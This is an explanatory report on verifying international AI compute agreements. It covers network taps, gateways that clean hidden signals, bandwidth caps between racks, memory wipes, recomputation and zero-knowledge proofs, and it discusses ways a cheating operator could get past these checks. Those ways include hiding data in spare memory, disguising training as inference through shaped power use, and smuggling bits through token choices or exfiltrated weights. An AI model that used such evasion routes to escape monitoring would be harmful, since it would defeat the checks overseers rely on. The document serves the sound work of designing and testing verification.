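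In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification. The first uses security features built into AI chips. Two more use separate devices: network taps, which copy the traffic passing between chips, and analogue sensors, which record measurements such as power use. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, so verification would still work if one layer failed. The approach suits large, fixed installations. Harack and colleagues expected severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

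### Why some researchers gave up on a shared chip

Rival states may never agree on a chip that both can trust. In the June 2026 system overview, Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits and did not change the layout, so even an electron microscope would probably miss the sabotage. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

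The other reason is that replacing the world's accelerators would take years, whereas Cankaya wants a system that technicians could add to existing datacenters within weeks or months, using parts already on the market. That timetable looks optimistic because each side would still need processors it trusts, and according to the overview, national security agencies take years to secure the supply of some of these.

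### How a network tap produces evidence

A tap records traffic as it passes and leaves the analysis for later. Cankaya's research note on taps describes the procedure:

1. **Declaration.** The prover tells the verifier what its chips are doing, including which code, data and models they use.
2. **Capture.** Taps on the cables copy the traffic.
3. **Hashing.** Each tap calculates a hash of the contents, the same kind of short fingerprint that Shavit proposed for snapshots of a chip's memory.
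4. **Commitment.** The tap signs the hashes and sends them to a log. The prover keeps the data, but can no longer change it without detection.
5. **Challenge.** At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover has to produce the matching data.
6. **Check.** Computers in a sealed environment confirm that the data match the hashes, and re-run the declared work to see whether it explains the traffic.

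The verifier never receives the data. It can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to fool future checks as well as present ones.

The tap only has to detect where each message begins and ends, hash it and send the hash on. A rewirable chip, or FPGA, can do this at the full speed of the link. Financial regulators already rely on similar equipment to keep complete, precisely timed records of traders who may want to hide what they did. The German stock exchange has disclosed that it uses dozens of such devices. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA-based network card that is approved for secret German, EU and NATO information. These are good precedents for the engineering but weaker ones for the politics, because a rival state can refuse the kind of equipment that a trading firm has to accept from its regulator.

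### What taps would cost

The frontend network, which connects the datacenter to the outside world, is the cheapest place to tap. Cankaya starts with a unit of 256 GPUs serving a DeepSeek model, which would produce about 385,000 tokens a second. OpenAI's streaming format wraps each token in a good deal of technical information, so even a short word like "Hello" takes up about 250 bytes. The traffic is therefore

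385,000 tokens per second × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB/s, or 0.77 gigabits per second

A cheap network card can handle ten gigabits per second, and a datacenter with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second. To be safe, the cost estimate for the taps allows for a hundred times that traffic. The parts would cost $885,000, based on about 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each. That is about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Colossus 1 datacenter cost.

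Even if the parts cost a hundred times more than estimated, they would add only 1 percent to the cost. But the estimate leaves out guards, the sealed environment and the computers that re-run the work. Operators would also want spare taps, because a failed tap would cut off the machines behind it, and one 256-GPU unit might earn about $100,000 a day.

The backend network, which includes the links among accelerators and to storage, is harder to tap because it carries far more data and tolerates much less delay.

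| Where the taps go | What passes through | Share of datacenter cost | Likely coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend | Requests, answers, administrators' commands | Under 0.01% | Everything |
| Links to storage | Training data, model weights, checkpoints | 0.3–0.5% | Everything, as hashes |
| Optical links among accelerators | Partial results of calculations | 0.2–1.5% | Random samples |

A tap on the traffic among accelerators would probably have to store samples of it rather than just hashes, because there is too much traffic to store in full and the prover may not be able to recreate it exactly enough to match a hash. A tap also misses any traffic that stays at a lower level of the network. Google links more than 9,000 of its TPUs into one group, so taps placed only between groups could miss an entire frontier training run. A verifier would then have to rely on the frontend and storage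 taps.

In principle, frontend taps could be enough, since whatever the prover learns from its chips must eventually leave the building. Cankaya recommends starting with these taps, then adding taps on storage. The cost estimates come from one researcher's calculations, though engineers at Amodo Design commented on them.

### Glass, copper and encryption

An optical splitter is a simple way to tap a fibre. The most basic kind is two fibres with their glass cores fused so that some light passes from one to the other. The splitter contains no electronics and adds no delay, but leaves less light for the original receiver. Cankaya does not yet know whether backend links have enough light to spare, or whether an amplified signal would be clean enough to use. The cheaper "multimode" fibre in many datacenters has no suitable amplifier, so operators would have to replace the transceivers at its ends.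 Sampling many links may also require optical switches that are in limited supply.

Copper cables are harder to tap. Datacenters use them for fast connections of up to a few metres, mostly within a rack, and nobody can passively split an electrical signal at these speeds. A tap has to turn the signal into digital data, copy it and send it on. One option is to have the switch inside the rack copy some of its own traffic, which would cause no delay but would need a new chip from the switch's maker. Another is to adapt a retimer, a device that cleans up a weakening signal along the cable. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay at each step, and their makers would have to add an output for the copy. Either approach would take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

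This problem is growing because manufacturers are using copper to connect larger groups of accelerators. As more work fits inside one group, an optical tap can capture less of it. Nvidia already links 72 GPUs with copper and plans to link 576.

The SL5 draft's encrypted links between accelerators create the conflict that participants in the Berkeley workshop noticed, because a tap on such a link records only ciphertext. The tap can still hash the ciphertext, and the prover can give the key to the sealed environment after the connection ends. But if the key never leaves a secure enclave, even the server's owner can't hand it over. Nvidia's plans for confidential computing will make such links more common, and the research note still lists encrypted traffic as an open problem.

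### The Secure Gateway Device

Hashing a message does not remove a signal hidden in it, so Cankaya and colleagues designed a frontend tap that also cleans the traffic. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit between the point where the datacenter decrypts incoming traffic and the network that leads to individual servers. It would overwrite technical details that could carry a hidden signal, even out the timing, and hash the contents. Researchers have studied such devices, called active wardens, since the 1980s, but have usually assumed that one party owned and trusted the warden.

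Some of the replacement values must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack a connection. But if either side chose them, it could hide messages in them. In the design, each side's device therefore picks a number and commits to it, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway derives the value it uses from both. As long as one side's number was random, the other side can't control the result.

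The gateway lets the prover run secret work but is meant to stop the results from getting out. The research note by Cankaya estimates that roughly 100 bits per second would still leak after cleaning. At that rate, one terabyte of stolen or secretly trained weights would take about 2,500 years to leave. But nobody has tested the figure on real datacenter traffic, and the note calls such leaks the most important unknown in judging whether frontend taps are enough. The gateway also depends on guards or sensors to ensure that no other connection leaves the building, and it can't detect undeclared chips.

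Cankaya and colleagues expect traffic to reach the building encrypted, while the research note from the same month says it is often already readable. Both are plausible because datacenter networks vary, so engineers would have to check each site before deciding where to put the gateway.

### How each side checks the other's equipment

The June 2026 overview, posted in draft on the forum LessWrong as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, combines taps and gateways into a complete system. The system is meant to verify detailed rules, such as a ban on using an approved model for forbidden purposes. Cankaya argues that this takes more than knowing the total FLOP or the split between training and inference, and wants records that can identify every individual run of a model.

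Suppose the verifier wants to check one answer that a model gave a month ago. It sends the relevant hashes over a one-way link to an isolated environment inside the prover's building. The prover supplies the matching data and the information needed to repeat the calculation. Each side has its own computer there, and both receive the same data, re-run the model and check whether the rules were followed. If neither finds a problem, they may release only the list of hashes they checked.

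The design works by giving each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends.

| Equipment | Who relies on it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Verifier | The prover gets a copy of every hash and recalculates it |
| Gateway that removes hidden signals from the tap's output | Prover | The verifier compares what the gateway forwards with what the tap sent |
| Computers that re-run the work | Each side relies on its own | Nothing leaves unless the two agree |
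| Splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Both | Both inspect them, and can take samples to a laboratory |

The only parts that both sides must accept are analogue ones, such as splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. Other failures, such as a re-run that gives the wrong result, are ambiguous. The prover might have lied, but a cosmic ray could also have flipped a bit, or the checking software could have made an error. Treating every error as cheating would soon destroy an agreement, but ignoring errors would give cheaters an excuse. Cankaya wants the parties to test for typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate them, but doesn't specify the procedure. The parties would also need to limit how many faults the verifier's equipment may have, since someone could use deliberate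 faults to leak a little information.

The system relies on trust in physical security rather than in a shared chip. People or cameras have to watch who enters the datacenter and what they touch, and sensors have to detect suspicious radio signals and sound. Attackers could practise on a secret copy of the whole setup, but they would still have to defeat several defences at once, and one failed attempt would expose a state that wants to stay hidden. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the defences failing independently, which only hostile testing could establish.

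### Limiting the links between racks

Interconnect limits need much less equipment because they control only how much data passes between groups of chips. Kulp and others proposed the idea in 2024. Racks that train a model together must exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, at every step. A rack that only answers users' questions sends out short pieces of text and needs to exchange little data with other racks.

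Suppose an agreement removes the backend links between racks and caps each rack's frontend at 10 MB/s. The gradients for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, come to one terabyte, so sending them takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

A training step might normally take 10 seconds, so ordinary training would become about 10,000 times slower. Inference could continue if the operator sent tokens in compact form. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 MB/s at two bytes per token. Sending each token in the 250-byte wrapper would require about 180 MB/s.

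Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried the method on two rented machines with two A100 GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the machines on average, while text inference sent around 10 KB/s. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s, still under the 1 MB/s threshold. Loading a model exceeded the threshold, so a real system would need an exception for it.

They then tried DiLoCo, a method in which each machine trains mostly on its own and only occasionally shares results. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still far above the threshold. This result is encouraging, although production clusters are thousands of times larger and use faster links. The monitor also ran as ordinary software on the prover's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". Around the same time, Amodo Design built a prototype that limits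 bandwidth with programmable network cards.

### Training that needs less communication

A bandwidth cap slows training only as long as training needs to send a lot of data, and researchers have been reducing that need for reasons unrelated to treaties. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained by about 20 groups of machines that exchanged updates every 30 steps, with each update compressed to less than a hundredth of its full size. If the same savings applied to a model with a trillion weights, 30 steps would take 5 minutes to compute, and the update would take about 45 minutes to send at 10 MB/s. Training would be around ten times slower, instead of 10,000 times slower.

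A treaty might need much more than a tenfold slowdown. If a state could hide a thousandth of the world's AI chips, it could train on those at a thousandth of full speed, whatever happened in its monitored datacenters. A verifier would therefore want to slow the monitored chips about a thousandfold, and slowing them further would gain little.

The tenfold figure is weak evidence of the real slowdown, which could be much larger, or smaller if the methods improve. Covenant-72B is far smaller than a frontier model, and a frontier datacenter might have to coordinate thousands of groups of machines instead of 20. Nobody compared Covenant-72B with the same model trained in the ordinary way. A controlled comparison of a related method found no loss of quality, but the model had only 2 billion weights and was trained on only 16 groups of machines.

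By the same arithmetic, a lower cap of 1 MB/s would slow training about 90-fold, but it might be too tight for a busy rack that needs 1.4 MB/s for inference.

Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because much of it consists of generating text, which looks like inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, and that whether any quickly installed system could work remains an open question. A later note in the post gives a more optimistic assessment of combining limits with other checks, such as recomputing outputs. Periodic memory wipes could also help by erasing a rack's training progress before the rack could send much of it elsewhere.

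### Plan A and the calls to pace AI

These methods became part of a detailed political proposal in July 2026, when AI Futures Project published Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit recommends this course but does not predict it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to datacenters that each side could audit. The verification technology would take one or two years to prepare.

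For verification, Plan A combines interconnect limits, memory wipes, and network taps with recomputation. It also considers zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing its data, but these are still very slow. The estimate behind the plan is that a Chinese programme might hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Slowing monitored chips a thousandfold matches the low, most optimistic end of that range. At the high end, slowing them more than about 70-fold would add little. A cap might therefore be closer to good enough if more chips were hidden, though the agreement as a whole would be weaker.

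Interconnect limits alone could not enforce the later stages of Plan A. In those stages, the two countries would keep training new models, up to a capability ceiling that they would raise together. A verifier would have to know which model each datacenter was training and how capable it was, and counting bytes can't show either.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether verification would be fast enough. If finding a violation took several days, self-improving AI systems might already have given the cheater a decisive lead. Forethought also thinks verification would be very hard to make highly reliable, especially if a cheater could use millions of expert-level AIs to search for flaws in the monitoring. Taps add to the delay in detection if inspectors check their records days later, whereas a cap on the cables acts immediately.

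Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among them. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), requests "technical and governance tools" but does not specify a method or what a verifier should be able to prove.

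*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. It suggests that the United States might start with its own companies and seek international agreement later. Engineers would then have an easier first task, because a domestic regulator does not have to protect itself against a hostile state. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. To check either kind of pacing, a regulator would need to test models as well as monitor hardware.

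Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* responds to the employees' statement by listing three more specific claims that a company might have to prove: that certain chips are only running inference, that they are serving a particular model that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data. Interconnect limits are mainly relevant to the first claim, while taps with recomputation could in principle support all three. Amodo asks governments and AI companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools work for only one.

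Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes, so its results should be better evidence than calculations from parts lists.

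## Laboratory tests of memory wiping and recomputation

Most plans for monitoring a datacenter from outside use two procedures that a small team can try in a laboratory. One is the memory wipe, which overwrites a machine's memory in a way the verifier can check. The other is recomputation, which reruns a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. Recomputation relies on the last of the four early assumptions, that a workload run twice gives the same result.

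### How a memory wipe works

A network tap records only data sent over the network. A rack could keep an undeclared model in memory and train it for days without sending anything out. Regular wipes would erase that progress, and the operator could then reload only approved files. But the verifier doesn't trust the prover's machine, so it can't rely on the machine's report that the memory is empty.

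The solution is to have the prover fill the memory with data that the verifier can check, which leaves no room for anything else. Sending enough random data for a whole rack, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo Design instead has the machine generate the data, using a method from Bursuc and colleagues:

1. The verifier sends a short random seed.
2. The machine uses the seed to calculate a long series of values, called labels, and writes them to memory. Most labels are hashes of earlier labels, so nobody can calculate one without first calculating those before it.
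3. The verifier works out some of the labels for itself and asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations.
4. The machine must answer within a time limit that allows it to read a label from memory but not to calculate the label again.

A prover who keeps a secret file has to leave out the labels that belong in that space. If the file takes up 1 percent of the memory, 300 random requests have about a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one missing label.

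The first few labels are quick to recalculate, so a cheating prover could safely leave them out. The method therefore stores only "robust" labels, which take many hashes to rebuild, and discards the rest. All the memory must be full at the same time, or the prover could keep the file by moving it to another disk before the wipe reaches it.

### What Amodo measured

Amodo's engineers first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer with 2 GB of memory. A wipe can't overwrite the operating system that runs it, so they built a minimal operating system without even display drivers. An early version wiped more than 1,900 MB of the memory and all of an attached drive, but it was slow.

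They then moved to a server with Nvidia H200s. Filling 130 GiB (about 140 GB) takes 4.4 billion robust labels of 32 bytes each. Generating them as one connected series would take 9.1 trillion hashes, more than 2,000 times the number of labels stored. The server's main processor managed 40.9 million hashes per second, so

9.1 × 10¹² hashes ÷ 40.9 × 10⁶ hashes per second ≈ 61 hours

Splitting the memory into small chunks, each with its own series of labels, cut this time sharply, because shorter series have fewer labels to discard and 32 processor threads can work on different chunks at once. The chunks can be small because rebuilding a label only has to take longer than the verifier will wait. Amodo assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which the processor can calculate about 40,900 hashes, and chose a series in which rebuilding any stored label takes at least 65,536 hashes. Each chunk fills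 only about 2 MB. The GPU fills its own memory using a different hash function, which makes it harder for either processor to help the other cheat.

From these tests, Amodo estimated that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. The safety margin is fairly thin because the processor would need 1.6 milliseconds to rebuild a missing label, and a hidden chip designed for hashing might do it within the time limit. But reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and datacenter switches add only microseconds, so a real verifier could probably set a tighter limit.

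These figures come from a corrected version of the post. The original calculation left out part of the requirement to use only robust labels, and Amodo explained the error when it published the new results. Such mistakes are easy to miss because a wipe with weak labels looks the same as a sound one until somebody tries to cheat.

Disks are much slower. Amodo filled a 1 TB drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB/s. After about 12 GiB, the speed dropped sharply and then fluctuated between 70 and 180 MiB/s. The drive averaged 160 MiB/s and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours, but this figure is extrapolated from one drive, and writing to several drives in parallel might be faster. Drives also contain spare storage that the server can't normally address, about 110 TB per rack by one estimate.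 A prover who rewrote the drive's control software could hide data there.

One proposal for Plan A, the US-China slowdown scenario, is to keep disks out of the racks. After each wipe, a rack would load approved weights from a separate storage bank. Amodo is also looking into separate storage and into wiping only part of a system at a time.

The time a wipe takes limits how often a rack can be wiped. Under a cap of 10 MB/s, a full update to a trillion-weight model takes about 28 hours to leave a rack, so a daily wipe would come too late to stop most of it. Wiping every six hours would let out only about a fifth of the update between wipes, but each wipe takes 43 minutes, so wiping would take up about 12 percent of the rack's time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers wiping every few minutes, so that new checkpoints disappear before they can be fully uploaded to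 other servers, but Amodo's method is far too slow for that.

### Why a repeated calculation can differ

Chips store each value with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

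A GPU divides long sums among many circuits and combines the partial results in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together. The resulting differences in the totals are usually tiny. But if two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then differ too.

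For *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya ran language models on rented Nvidia GPUs, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the type of chip, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. Two A100s from different cloud companies also gave identical results. Changing the batch size usually changed the result, but changing the content of the other requests in the batch never did.

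Some models that stored their weights as integers were an exception. Their software let several circuits add to the same total in whatever order they finished, and that order varied from run to run. Switching to different software for the same model fixed the problem.

For inference, this supports Shavit's expectation that a verifier could repeat declared work and compare the results. Much of the apparent random noise came from unrecorded settings. The evidence is weaker for training, because Cankaya tested only inference and training uses additional calculations in which circuits may update the same total in an unpredictable order. Deterministic alternatives to these calculations exist, and frontier developers already prefer them.

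### Reproducing every bit

A verifier may not want to rely on the same chips as the prover, so Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It reproduced the calculations of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as run on four types of Nvidia GPU. In one test of the model's attention calculations, all 71 million intermediate values matched exactly. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models, though Cankaya examined the code of one and found no new kind of arithmetic.

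The prover would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the GPUs shared the work, and the batch size at every step. Of these, only the batch size changes constantly, and it is a single number. The rounding errors act as a fingerprint of this setup. If a prover secretly added its own requests to a batch, the output would no longer match the recorded batch size, at least where batch size affects the rounding.

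Another approach is to write software that gives the same result for any batch size. The AI company Thinking Machines did this in 2025 and lost about 20 percent of its output, according to Cankaya. Participants in an online discussion of Plan A later cited a loss of 5 percent for the company's production training. DeepSeek reported minimal overhead for the deterministic software behind its V4 models. Such software makes checking simpler but removes the fingerprint that could reveal extra requests, so a verifier might prefer ordinary software.

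Some commercial systems also rely on repeatable results. *EigenAI* (2026) combines deterministic inference with a formal process for challenging an answer, which the service settles by rerunning the calculation. It is meant to guard against a dishonest service provider, a much weaker adversary than a state.

A commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, Cankaya's draft design, objects that making one model deterministic is little evidence that a whole fleet can be, because some operations have no deterministic version, much of the software is closed, and any update can break exact agreement without warning. The commenter expects that the cost would drive serious work off the monitored hardware. Cankaya's own tests partly support the point about updates. Updating Nvidia's software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, though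 updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. A verifier could handle updates by keeping a copy of every version in use, but it would need the prover's help to obtain any private software.

### Checks that allow small differences

A verifier can avoid most of these problems by accepting results that are close enough. Two methods from 2025 do this.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025), the prover saves a compact fingerprint of some of the model's internal values. Similar calculations give similar fingerprints, unlike an ordinary hash, which changes completely if one bit changes, so the verifier can recalculate the values and measure the difference. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the values themselves. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms.

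*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) needs only the answer and the random seed. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software chooses among them using random numbers generated from the seed. If the verifier uses the same seed, its choices should match an honest answer at almost every token, and any mismatches should occur where two tokens were nearly tied. Larger mismatches suggest that the prover ran something else. Within 300 tokens, DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from one whose weights had been secretly cut to 4 bits. It requires no extra work from the prover. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the company's pilot on a rack of H200s uses DiFR.

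*Fides*, an open-source software testbed for verification, includes its own versions of both methods. In one of its tests, a cheater who matched only the model's most likely token at each step failed the DiFR check, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. The tests were software simulations, and nobody attacked a working system.

Any tolerance gives a prover some room to hide messages, because when two tokens would both pass, the choice between them can carry a secret bit. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to be by far the largest hidden channel left after their gateway has cleaned the traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested a check that cut the information a thief could hide in a 30-billion-parameter model's answers to less than 0.5 percent, with false alarms on 0.01 percent of honest tokens. *Can governments quickly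 and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that stopping a developer from smuggling out reinforcement-learning data would require a limit below 0.01 percent. If the two percentages are comparable, tolerant checks would have to improve about fiftyfold, which is a good reason to keep working on exact checks.

### How many computations to check

Running everything again would take as much computing power as the datacenter itself. Instead, the prover commits to a record of all its work, and the verifier then picks a random sample. If the verifier checks a fraction f of the computations and the prover cheats in n of them, then

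chance of escaping = (1 − f)ⁿ

If a verifier checks 0.1 percent of computations and recognises every cheat it checks, a cheat repeated 1,000 times escapes detection with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

| Times the prover cheats | Chance of escaping if 0.1% are checked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% |

Sampling works well for detecting a hidden training run, which needs a very large number of undeclared computations. But it would almost certainly miss a single forbidden answer, so it is poorly suited to enforcing a rule against particular uses of an approved model.

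A larger datacenter doesn't need a larger sample to catch the same rate of cheating. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1 percent of all records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, whatever the total. With an average of 6,000 tokens per record and a model with 100 billion active weights, that comes to

2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token × 3,200 × 6,000 tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

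Three large server processors could do this in a day at ordinary efficiency. Imitating a GPU's rounding would probably take at least ten times as many, which is still only about 30.

False alarms also accumulate. If one honest record in 10,000 failed its check, 3,200 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every three days. Cankaya expects a complete system to screen millions of workloads a day, which would produce hundreds of false alarms a day at the same error rate. Exact checks should produce far fewer, because they don't need a threshold for how much difference to allow.

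### Proving a result without revealing it

Recomputation requires the prover to put its secrets into a machine that the verifier trusts, even if that machine is sealed. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by letting the prover show that an answer came from a particular model without disclosing the weights.

The obstacle is that proofs are slow to generate. In the 2026 discussion of Plan A, one participant reported that proving a single output token took more than a million times as long as producing it. The models in the test were tiny, so the figure for a frontier model could be quite different. But the participant argued that a millionfold overhead might be practical, because the verifier could wait until the model had produced its tokens and then choose at random which ones to have proved. A datacenter that used 0.1 percent of its computing power for proofs could prove one token in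 a billion. The prover could then expect to produce roughly a billion false tokens before being caught, enough to carry a few gigabytes of hidden data.

A contributor to Plan A who had consulted specialists replied that a proof has to cover every token in the context, meaning all the text the model has read so far. For a typical context of 10,000 tokens, each proof would take a further 10,000 times as much computation, so the datacenter could check only one token in ten trillion.

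The first participant questioned whether this was necessary. A model saves intermediate results for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. If the prover committed to hashes of these results, a proof could cover just one step. But a cheater could then hide data in the saved results as well as in the token. At about 30 kilobytes per step, a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes. The participant did not find this too worrying, but 30 terabytes is enough for several copies of a trillion-weight model, so the proposal would also need a strict limit on traffic.

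Other researchers hope to reduce the computation that proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme that checks random parts of a calculation and takes milliseconds instead of minutes. It shows only that the result is approximately correct, so it may leave some of the same room for hidden messages as other checks that tolerate error. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that proofs can be practical even for training, and aim for an overhead of less than 10 percent. Achieving this would be a large advance, because earlier systems covered only inference or light fine-tuning of models with up to about 13 billion weights.

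### Telling training from inference

Recomputation can confirm that a declared program ran, but someone still has to decide whether the program was allowed. If the rules permit only approved models and inference code, the verifier can check the program against a list. If they also permit other software, the verifier would have to recognise training, possibly in code written to disguise it, and no test can do this perfectly for every possible program.

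One approach is to look for physical signs of training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trained a classifier on readings that GPUs report about themselves, using nine types of GPU. The classifier correctly identified every new undisguised workload on those GPUs. Because a chip's owner could falsify these readings, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used physical side channels instead. Its detectors caught 94 to 100 percent of undisguised training runs across 17 models, with a threshold set so that no genuine inference in the data triggered an alarm. The weight-update step was the most recognisable part of training.

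The main difficulty is that a prover could disguise training as inference. In one experiment, an AI model wrote a training program whose power draw traced the outline of a reclining man. The program varied the size of its matrix calculations to change its power use, but every calculation was part of genuine training. The outline was imperfect, but a prover who can control power use this way can probably imitate the power use of inference too. The side-channel study also tested four evasion strategies, each of which slowed training down. A detector that cheaters can fool could therefore still be useful if fooling it slows their training enough.

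Ansari expects the distinction between training and inference to become less useful for governance, because models gain more from computation at answer time and the two kinds of work are becoming more alike.

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026), Reuter and colleagues proposed checking a different property, one that doesn't require the verifier to read the prover's code. They call a workload compartmentalized if it breaks down into separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation. Inference fits this description because anyone with the input and a fixed copy of the model can reproduce one answer without knowing about the others. The inputs are also small, since a million tokens take up about 2 megabytes.

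A training run doesn't break down this way, because each step depends on all the steps before it. Reproducing the final model from a trillion-token run would take about a million times as much input and computation as reproducing one very long answer. A prover could declare each training step as a separate piece, but it would then have to supply the current state of the model as input. For a large model, this state takes up 10 to 20 terabytes, millions of times more than the 2 megabytes for an answer.

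The gap is so large that a verifier could set generous limits and still exclude ordinary frontier training. Reuter and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that even a training method designed to evade their protocols would fail, but others have only begun to examine this argument. The protocols also don't seem to stop a state from running inference on monitored chips to generate training data, then training on that data with hidden chips.

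Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on this idea without recomputation. It proposes dividing a datacenter into groups of machines just large enough to run today's biggest models, limiting the traffic into and out of each group, and sending users' requests to groups at random. Lucid estimates that secretly training a model ten times larger than the current frontier would then take at least 350 times as much computing power. An AI research tool produced this estimate, and nobody has built or attacked the system. The protection would be weaker for smaller models and for entirely new training methods.

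### From one server to 100,000 chips

Cankaya and colleagues consider a demonstration with one inference server representative of larger systems, because operators would mostly add more of the same hardware. This is reasonable for the volume of checking. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya estimates that 100,000 GPUs would handle 200 million tokens per second. At that rate, proving one token in a billion would require one proof every five seconds, and proving one in ten trillion would require one about every 14 hours.

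A large datacenter also has problems that a single server doesn't. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a training run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about once every half hour. The records would have to show what each machine was doing at each stop and how the work resumed. A frontier model may run on many GPUs that exchange results constantly, while Cankaya's exact imitation covers a model that fits on one GPU. Lucid points out that developers might have to redesign models and the software around them to remove steps whose timing varies. According to *Fides*, Amodo has graded work on a reproducible inference system as "not started" and memory wipes as "uncertain".

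Wiping is also harder to verify in a larger datacenter. It need not take longer, because all the trays can fill their memory in parallel, but the verifier must make sure that no data moves to a tray that has already passed. A small amount of memory also stays unwiped in each tray, which Amodo aims to keep below 1 GiB. At four GPUs per tray, 100,000 GPUs fill 25,000 trays, and 1 GiB in each adds up to about 27 terabytes. If the prover could spread data across the trays and collect it again, that would be enough to hold the 10 to 20 terabytes needed to resume training a large model. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.
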